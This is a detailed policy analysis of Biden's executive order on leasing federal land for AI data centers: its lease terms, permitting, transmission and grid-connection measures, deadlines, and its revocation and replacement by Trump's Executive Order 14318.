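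Section 4(i) would have added stricter rules for the computing hardware at DoD sites. DoD had a year to issue regulations that met the government's "high-impact" standards for cloud services and carried penalties. DOE had to impose substantively the same requirements as far as the law allowed. Trump revoked the order about six months before the regulations were due in January 2026.

Under clause (v), a company would have signed a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute on joint research and evaluations of models, to assess national security and other significant risks. The clause covers any model "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored" at the site, so a company that rented out computing power would have had to consider its customers' models too. The clause does not set a passing grade or let the institute block a release, so a company could still have legally sold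 a model that did badly.

Clause (vi) gave the secretaries of defense and energy wide discretion over developers' funding. Developers would have had to report the investors behind the data center and the models on it, and to limit the role of anyone either secretary considered a security concern. The clause listed no countries and set no minimum stake. This could have mattered to companies seeking money from the Gulf, such as Microsoft, which had announced a $100 billion infrastructure partnership with BlackRock and MGX, an Emirati investor.

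The developer would also have had to offer the government its models for national security work, at market rates or better (clause (vii)). Where feasible, it would have had to provide them in a way that did not lock agencies into one supplier.

### The case for trading power for security

Soon after the order, IFP published a proposal arguing that the government should use energy policy to get AI developers to improve their security. It reasoned that a rival state could steal a leading model and gain most of the benefit for a small part of the cost, because training such a model is very expensive but running a stolen copy is fairly cheap. Much of the damage would fall on the public rather than the developer.

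IFP next argues that companies will not fix this on their own, because they are in a race and any company that spends enough to keep out China's best hackers risks falling behind those that don't. It cites a RAND report, which found that stopping the most capable attackers would take far more investment than companies were on course to make. But the government controls faster access to power, which all of the companies want. If it gives that help only to companies that meet high security standards, good security becomes a commercial advantage.

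The plan's weakest premise is that the government's offer is valuable enough. A company can avoid these terms by building on private land, so the bargain works only if a federal site saves it more than the conditions cost. Raj Joshi of the credit rating firm Moody's thought federal land would reduce the permitting burden but expected power to remain a key constraint, according to Bisnow's *Biden Issues Executive Order Freeing Up Federal Land For Data Centers*. IFP was less optimistic about permits, because building on federal land automatically triggers federal environmental review, which a private site may avoid. If IFP is right, land alone gives developers very little reason to accept security requirements. IFP's own plan therefore added federal financing and the emergency powers of the Defense Production Act, for zones with clusters of at least 5 gigawatts.

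This argument also explains IFP's objection to the clean power clause. Each condition makes the offer less attractive to developers, and IFP would have used the conditions to require security instead. It argued that gas turbines had to supply much of the power in the near term. Someone who cares more about the climate could accept the same reasoning and still choose to require clean power, because the argument supports attaching conditions without establishing which ones.

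Enforcement would have been difficult too. If a tenant failed a security standard after spending tens of billions of dollars, DOE could hardly have evicted it, and the lease would have needed carefully drafted smaller penalties. IFP also doubted that existing standards would stop the best attackers. It wanted intelligence agencies to help design the data centers, screen staff and test the defenses, none of which clause (iv) requires.

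### Labor standards and American chips

Section 4(g)(viii) of the order includes high labor standards and prevailing wages, meaning the going local rate for each trade, in a factor for choosing winning developers. The same factor covers apprenticeships and project labor agreements, which are union contracts that set the terms of a construction job before anyone is hired. The White House statement lists "high labor standards" and prevailing wages among developers' "lease obligations", but they are not among the ten terms in section 4(h). Parvini likewise reported that the order required labor agreements, but the text gives such an agreement as one example of how an applicant could show high standards.

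Section 4(e) required applicants to submit a labor plan. The departments could have copied the plan's promises into the lease, but the order did not direct them to. A company with excellent financing and engineers could have won with a mediocre labor plan, and a union would then have had no lease term to cite.

The chip condition, by contrast, is a lease term. Clause (x) gave companies two ways to comply. They could buy an "appropriate share", measured by value, of their most advanced processors from factories in the United States, or submit a plan to test and approve American-made chips for their data centers as soon as practicable. The government would have set the share separately for each project, according to the Insurance Journal, which noted that Washington was then spending more than $30 billion to subsidize American chipmaking. The term would also have given American chip factories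 customers.

The chip term in clause (x) had a possible loophole. It applied to "AI developers owning and operating" frontier data centers, but the opening of section 4(h) let one company own a facility and another run it. A property company that owned the building and an AI company that operated it might both have argued that the term did not apply to them.

### Too weak or too burdensome

Reactions to the order were mixed. The League of Conservation Voters welcomed a move toward renewable energy in its *LCV Statement on Data Center Executive Order* (2025). Senator Whitehouse, who had warned against a fast-track plan in December, praised the order. Others thought the safeguards were too weak. Demand Progress, an internet policy group, appreciated some of the consumer protections but called the order "a giveaway to Big Tech snake oil salesmen", Bisnow reported. A clean energy advocate quoted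 by CIO Dive warned of more subsidies for technology companies and higher bills for consumers.

Under clause (iii), a developer would have paid market rent and the government's costs for reviewing its project, which makes "giveaway" hard to justify. It would have received faster permits and access to scarce sites, which are worth money, but section 4 offered no cash. The critics had a better case on enforcement, because the two secretaries had discretion over which terms to include, section 4(h) sets no penalties, and local residents could not have sued under the order if a department left out the clean power clause.

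The White House made the opposite complaint in July 2025, writing in *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* that Biden's order "would have saddled" data centers on federal land with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The leasing provisions offer almost no support for the claim about DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). None of the ten lease terms or 16 selection factors mentions race, sex or diversity. The word "diversity" appears in section 4(c), but it refers to geology. The closest thing to a DEI requirement is probably the duty to consult tribes and local communities in section 4(k), which fell on the agencies, not on developers.

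The climate half of the criticism is fair. Clauses (ii) and (ix) are both about clean energy, and clause (ii) would have seriously burdened anyone trying to open a gigawatt data center by the end of 2027. A developer whose building was finished before its reactor could not have run the data center on ordinary gas in the meantime.

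## Deadlines for permits, power lines and grid connections

A company that won a federal site would still have needed permits to build, power lines that could carry enough electricity, and a grid operator's approval to connect. All three take time because agencies must study a project's effects before approving it, new lines cross many owners' land and use scarce equipment, and grid operators have a long queue of projects to study. Sections 6 to 8 of the order address these delays at federal sites, and section 9 extends some of the work nationwide.

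### Permits

Building on federal land triggers a review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which DOE or DoD would have had to complete before signing a lease. The quickest review is a categorical exclusion, in which the agency only checks that nothing unusual makes the project harmful. An environmental assessment is a short study of whether the effects could be significant. If they could be, the agency must write an environmental impact statement, which took about four years on average, according to the White House assessment of January 2025. In 2023, Congress limited impact statements to two years and environmental assessments to one.

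The order relied mainly on a single programmatic review, a study of a whole type of project, which DoD would lead (7(b)(ii)). DoD might, for example, have worked out how much water a gigawatt of servers uses under different cooling systems. Reviewers at each site could then have cited that work and checked only whether the local river could supply the water. DoD was to finish when the competition for sites closed, around 30 April 2025 (106 days after the signing), or as soon as possible afterwards. The agencies were to start any further site reviews after DoD had finished (7(b)(iii)), so a late programmatic review could have delayed every site.

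Section 9(b) directed agencies to look for categorical exclusions that could help AI infrastructure on federal sites, propose new ones and adopt suitable ones from each other. Even when a project is urgent, an agency can exclude it from fuller review only by showing that projects of its type normally have no significant environmental effect. That is hard to argue for a gigawatt data center with its own power plants. Exclusions suit smaller parts of the work, such as laying fiber-optic cables, drilling test wells and rebuilding existing power lines.

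The other permits depend on different officials:

- **Air.** State and local authorities issue many of the permits that large new sources of pollution need before construction. The order could only have the Environmental Protection Agency brief those authorities and advise developers (7(c)).
- **Water.** The Army Corps of Engineers, which is part of DoD, issues permits for filling wetlands and streams. Biden could set its priorities directly, and told it to aim for decisions by the end of 2025 (7(d)).
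- **Endangered species.** DOE and DoD were to finish consulting the Fish and Wildlife Service within 90 days where feasible (7(e)). That is already the standard period in the Endangered Species Act.

DoD, DOE and Interior also had to name staff to work on NEPA reviews for these sites. Under section 7(a), agencies were to aim to issue every construction permit by the end of 2025, or as soon afterwards as the law allowed. The departments were to announce winners by 30 June, so agencies would have had about six months to issue the permits.

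The Corps can also issue nationwide permits, which are standing approvals for common types of work. A developer that meets the conditions does not need an individual permit. Section 9(i) gave the Corps until 13 July 2025 to list those that data centers could use. The White House assessment says the Corps had already identified some and sent tailored advice to several large companies.

The Corps proposed a new set of nationwide permits on 18 June 2025, according to a letter from Senator Adam Schiff (2025). The final version lists data centers as an example under Nationwide Permit 39, which covers commercial developments (Troutman Pepper Locke, *US Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Package*, 2026). The Corps added the words in response to public comments, but data centers already qualified. The permit still allows the permanent loss of no more than half an acre of waters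 (Transect, *2026 Nationwide Permit Updates*, 2026), so a large campus could easily exceed the limit. The new wording removed some doubt but probably saved developers little time. *Energy, AI groups call for expanding streamlined water permits* (Willson, 2026) reports that data center lobbyists were asking for wider use of these permits by May 2026.

The order included separate measures for geothermal power, including a programmatic review and priority permitting in the Priority Geothermal Zones (7(f)). Within two days of the signing, the Bureau of Land Management announced an exclusion for drilling to confirm a geothermal resource on up to 20 acres, which could cut as much as a year from some exploration permitting (*BLM takes steps to accelerate geothermal energy development*). It also announced 23 exclusions adopted from other agencies.

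BLM said these measures supported the order's goals, but the order did not cause the drilling exclusion. Interior had proposed it in October 2024, and it took effect on 16 January 2025 under the Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Procedures for the Bureau of Land Management* (2025). The next day Interior proposed another exclusion, for exploration on up to 10 acres, which took effect on 28 April 2026 (Department of the Interior, 2026). By then BLM was crediting it to Trump's energy orders, in a release with the same title as the one from January 2025. No known record shows that Interior designated any Priority Geothermal Zones.

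### Power lines

Section 8(a) required DOE to take steps to give federal sites adequate transmission by the end of 2027. By 30 September 2025, DOE had to identify all its appropriate powers to plan, finance and build lines, and start using them (8(b)(i)). That clause names only one program, the Transmission Infrastructure Program of the Western Area Power Administration. This DOE agency runs lines in the West, so the program would have been of little use to a data center in Kentucky or South Carolina.

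DOE also has limited power over where lines go, because states approve most routes. The main exception is that the Federal Power Act lets DOE designate a "national interest" corridor where the grid is congested, and federal regulators can then approve some lines there that a state has blocked. Section 8(c) only required DOE to consider new corridors, based on future editions of a study it conducts every three years. That process was unlikely to produce a finished line by 2027.

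Getting more capacity from existing lines was more realistic than building new ones. Section 8(d) favors high-performance conductors, which carry more current on the same route, and equipment that lets operators run lines closer to their actual limits. Rebuilding a line avoids most disputes over a new route and may also avoid a long environmental review. The White House assessment notes that DOE had recently removed a 20-mile limit from its categorical exclusion for upgrading and rebuilding power lines.

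Even an approved line needs transformers, which change the voltage of electricity. Manufacturers may hesitate to build new factories if they fear that orders will fall. Section 8(e) therefore directed DOE to bring suppliers and buyers together, publish yearly forecasts of supply and demand, and consider buying transformers for later resale. These purchases would have moved some of the risk from manufacturers to taxpayers, because DOE would have been left with unsold transformers if demand fell. The order provided no money for these purchases, so DOE would have needed funds from Congress.

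### Grid connections

The order could not clear the queue of projects waiting to connect to the grid, so section 6 dealt with ways to avoid it. One was surplus interconnection service, the unused part of a power plant's right to send electricity to the grid. For example, a solar farm could share the connection of a 500-megawatt gas plant that runs for only a tenth of the year, as long as the two together never send out more than 500 megawatts. The grid operator has already studied the effect of that much power there, so the solar farm can avoid much of the usual wait.

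This would have been hard to reconcile with the order's clean power clause. The gas plant would tend to run when demand was highest, and the solar farm would then have to cut its output, just when the grid most needed reliable supply. Clean repowering avoids this conflict because a new clean plant at a fossil-fuel site replaces some of the old plant's output or capacity.

The White House assessment counted more than a hundred sites with retired coal plants whose grid connections might be reusable. Section 3(g)'s definition of clean repowering refers to replacing output from "existing generation sources", so a plant that closed years ago might not qualify. DOE could still have included that plant's connection in the list of underused connection points that section 6(b) required by 14 May 2025.

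Developers often cannot find spare capacity because grid operators treat information about their networks as sensitive. Section 6(a) told DOE to require grid operators to report surplus connections, spare transmission capacity, repowering sites and unfinished clean power projects that already had connection agreements. DOE would then put the owners in touch with the companies that had won federal sites. The idea was sensible and inexpensive, but it could only help where suitable capacity already existed close enough to a site.

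The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) sets the rules for connecting power plants to most of the interstate grid, but the order gave it no instructions. Section 3(a) of the Federal Register text excludes the independent regulators listed in 44 U.S.C. 3502(5), including FERC. Congress set up FERC so that its members would decide cases by their own votes, and Biden followed the usual practice of not giving such bodies orders. The order mentions FERC's chair only as someone for Interior to consult about BLM sites (section 4(b)). DOE can propose rules to FERC, as it later did under Trump for large electricity users, but the order did not require it to.

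The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial reactors, is on the same list, so the order could direct DOE and DoD to find places for reactors but could not speed up the licenses. Section 9(e) called for a joint list, by 13 July 2025, of up to ten high-priority sites where new nuclear plants could serve AI data centers by the end of 2035. The first data centers were supposed to reach full operation eight years earlier.

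### The main deadlines

Agencies may have met some of the deadlines marked "not checked" below.

| Due | Responsible | Duty | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2025 (60 days for the section 6 and 9 duties) | Interior | Designate five Priority Geothermal Zones, if possible (4(c)) | No record found |
| 15 March 2025 | DOE | Set reporting requirements for grid operators (6(a)) | Not checked |
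| 15 March 2025 | Permitting agencies | Assess categorical exclusions for AI infrastructure (9(b)(i)) | Not checked |
| 14 April 2025 (90 days) | DOE | Ask industry how large users connect to the grid (9(d)) | DOE's 7 April request covered its own sites; a national request was not checked |
| About 30 April 2025 | DoD | Finish the programmatic NEPA review (7(b)(ii)) | Not checked |
| 14 May 2025 (120 days) | DOE | List underused connection points (6(b)) | Not checked |
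| 14 May 2025 | Permitting agencies | Propose new categorical exclusions (9(b)(ii)) | Not checked |
| 30 June 2025 | DOE | Discuss grid upgrades with line owners near selected sites (6(c)) | DOE had not yet chosen its sites |
| 13 July 2025 (180 days) | Army Corps | List nationwide permits for data centers (9(i)) | List not checked; Corps named data centers in a permit in January 2026 |
| 13 July 2025 | DOE and DoD | List up to ten nuclear sites (9(e)(ii)) | Not checked |
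| 13 July 2025 | DOE | Hold meetings on transformer supply (8(e)(ii)) | Not checked |
| 30 September 2025 | DOE | Start using its powers to plan and finance lines (8(b)(i)) | Trump revoked the order first |
| 31 December 2025 | Permitting agencies | Issue all construction permits, as a goal (7(a)) | Trump revoked the order first |
| 31 December 2027 | DOE | Secure adequate transmission (8(a)) | Trump revoked the order first |

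The Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) overlaps with section 6. DOE asked companies about sources of surplus connection capacity and the grid operators serving its sites about opportunities and obstacles. Answers were voluntary, whereas section 6(a) called for mandatory reports that grid operators would update at least once a year.

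### Could the schedule have worked?

Suppose a company won a site on 30 June 2025 and applied for everything the next day. Some Corps water permits would take one and a half to two years, according to the White House assessment, and so would arrive between the end of 2026 and mid-2027. An impact statement and a new transmission line would each take about four years, until mid-2029. A new power plant that took the median time to connect would start operating in mid-2030. These steps would take about 15 years in sequence. Even if they all ran at the same time, they would take five years, and the site would be two and a half years late.

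These figures are rough. The four-year average for impact statements includes reviews from before the two-year limit. The five-year median for grid connections includes time for financing and construction, which faster grid studies would not shorten.

The assessment says companies can generally seek these approvals in parallel, and a developer can order equipment while it waits. But construction on the site can't start until the environmental review is finished. The order allowed two years for building, from January 2026 to December 2027. If an impact statement took its full two years, construction would start in mid-2027 and finish in mid-2029. If an environmental assessment took its full year, construction would still not finish until mid-2028. To meet the order's date, agencies had to finish the review in about half the time the law allows for an environmental assessment.

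The schedule was plausible only at a site that needed no impact statement, individual wetlands permit or long new power line, and where someone already held a grid connection. The criteria in section 4(a) favored such sites, which mattered a great deal because choosing the right site could save years, while extra staff at a permitting office might save months. DOE and DoD probably could not have found six such sites, particularly with room for enough new clean power.

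Wherever the site was, the order could not shorten state decisions on power line routes, change deadlines and public comment periods set by statute, or make factories deliver transformers sooner. Perkins Coie similarly warned developers that under DOE's April 2025 plan, which kept the 2027 date, they could still face environmental review, permitting and interconnection problems on DOE land.

### The revocation and Executive Order 14318

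Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, 190 days after Biden signed it and ten days after its 180-day deadlines. Most of the dated tasks in sections 6 to 9 were already due by then. The revocation mainly cancelled the later ones, such as the September transmission deadline, the one-year reports and the goals for the end of 2025 and 2027.

The order had outlasted many of Biden's policies. On 20 January, his first day back in office, Trump revoked 78 executive orders and presidential memoranda, according to Clifford Chance's *President Trump's First Seven Days in Office* (2025). They included Executive Order 14110 on AI safety, but GovCIO noted that Trump did not repeal the data center order that week. Clifford Chance also reported that officials then had 45 days to recommend more Biden policies for repeal. The order outlasted that review too.

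The best explanation is that Trump liked the order's central idea. "I'd like to see federal lands opened up for data centers," he told reporters that week. Shivaram (2025), in *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies*, took this to mean that Trump wanted to keep the order. The remark shows support only for using the land, since Trump did not mention clean power, security terms or the order's other conditions.

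DOE's April request fits this reading. It cites Trump's AI order of 23 January, not Biden's, but some of its language closely follows Biden's text. Its possible lease terms include having "non-federal parties" bear "all responsibility" for costs, including those of "transmission providers or transmission organizations". All three phrases appear in section 4(h)(iii) of Biden's order. DOE was apparently reusing the parts of the plan it wanted while the order was still in force. By July the White House had a replacement ready, and it cited the "DEI and climate requirements" in Biden's order to justify revoking it.

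Executive Order 14318, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), replaced Executive Order 14141. It kept the offer of federal land (section 9) and several of the methods for speeding up reviews. Agencies had ten days to identify useful categorical exclusions, and the White House's environmental council would coordinate new ones (section 5). The Army had 180 days to decide whether data centers needed a separate nationwide permit (section 8(b)). Wildlife agencies would review ten years of common construction work as a group, much as DoD's programmatic review would have grouped data centers.

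Trump's order dropped the clean power clause, the security and model-testing terms, and the calendar for leasing sites. Biden had asked the Environmental Protection Agency to help developers through the existing air permit process. Section 7(a) of Trump's order went further and required the agency to develop or modify regulations under the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and other laws.

The new order covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. A company no longer has to show that its site could train a frontier model, so a large center that only serves finished models to users would qualify. Suppliers can qualify too, such as an electrical transformer factory with at least $500 million in committed investment. The list of power equipment includes gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other "dispatchable baseload" sources, meaning plants that can run steadily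 when needed, but not solar or wind.

Section 3 of the new order added federal financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. Biden's order had only asked agencies to check whether their existing loan programs could help federal sites (8(g)). The new order also presumes that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not give the government enough control to trigger NEPA, so a $4 billion federal loan for a $10 billion data center on private land would normally need no environmental review. On federal land, the loan would also be exempt, but the lease would still need a review.

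Trump's Executive Order 14318 has no equivalent of section 6. Transmission lines and substations can get faster permits as supporting infrastructure, but DOE no longer has to collect data on spare grid capacity or match developers with existing connections. Grid connections had the longest delay in the White House's January figures, and the order left them to FERC, the grid operators and the states.
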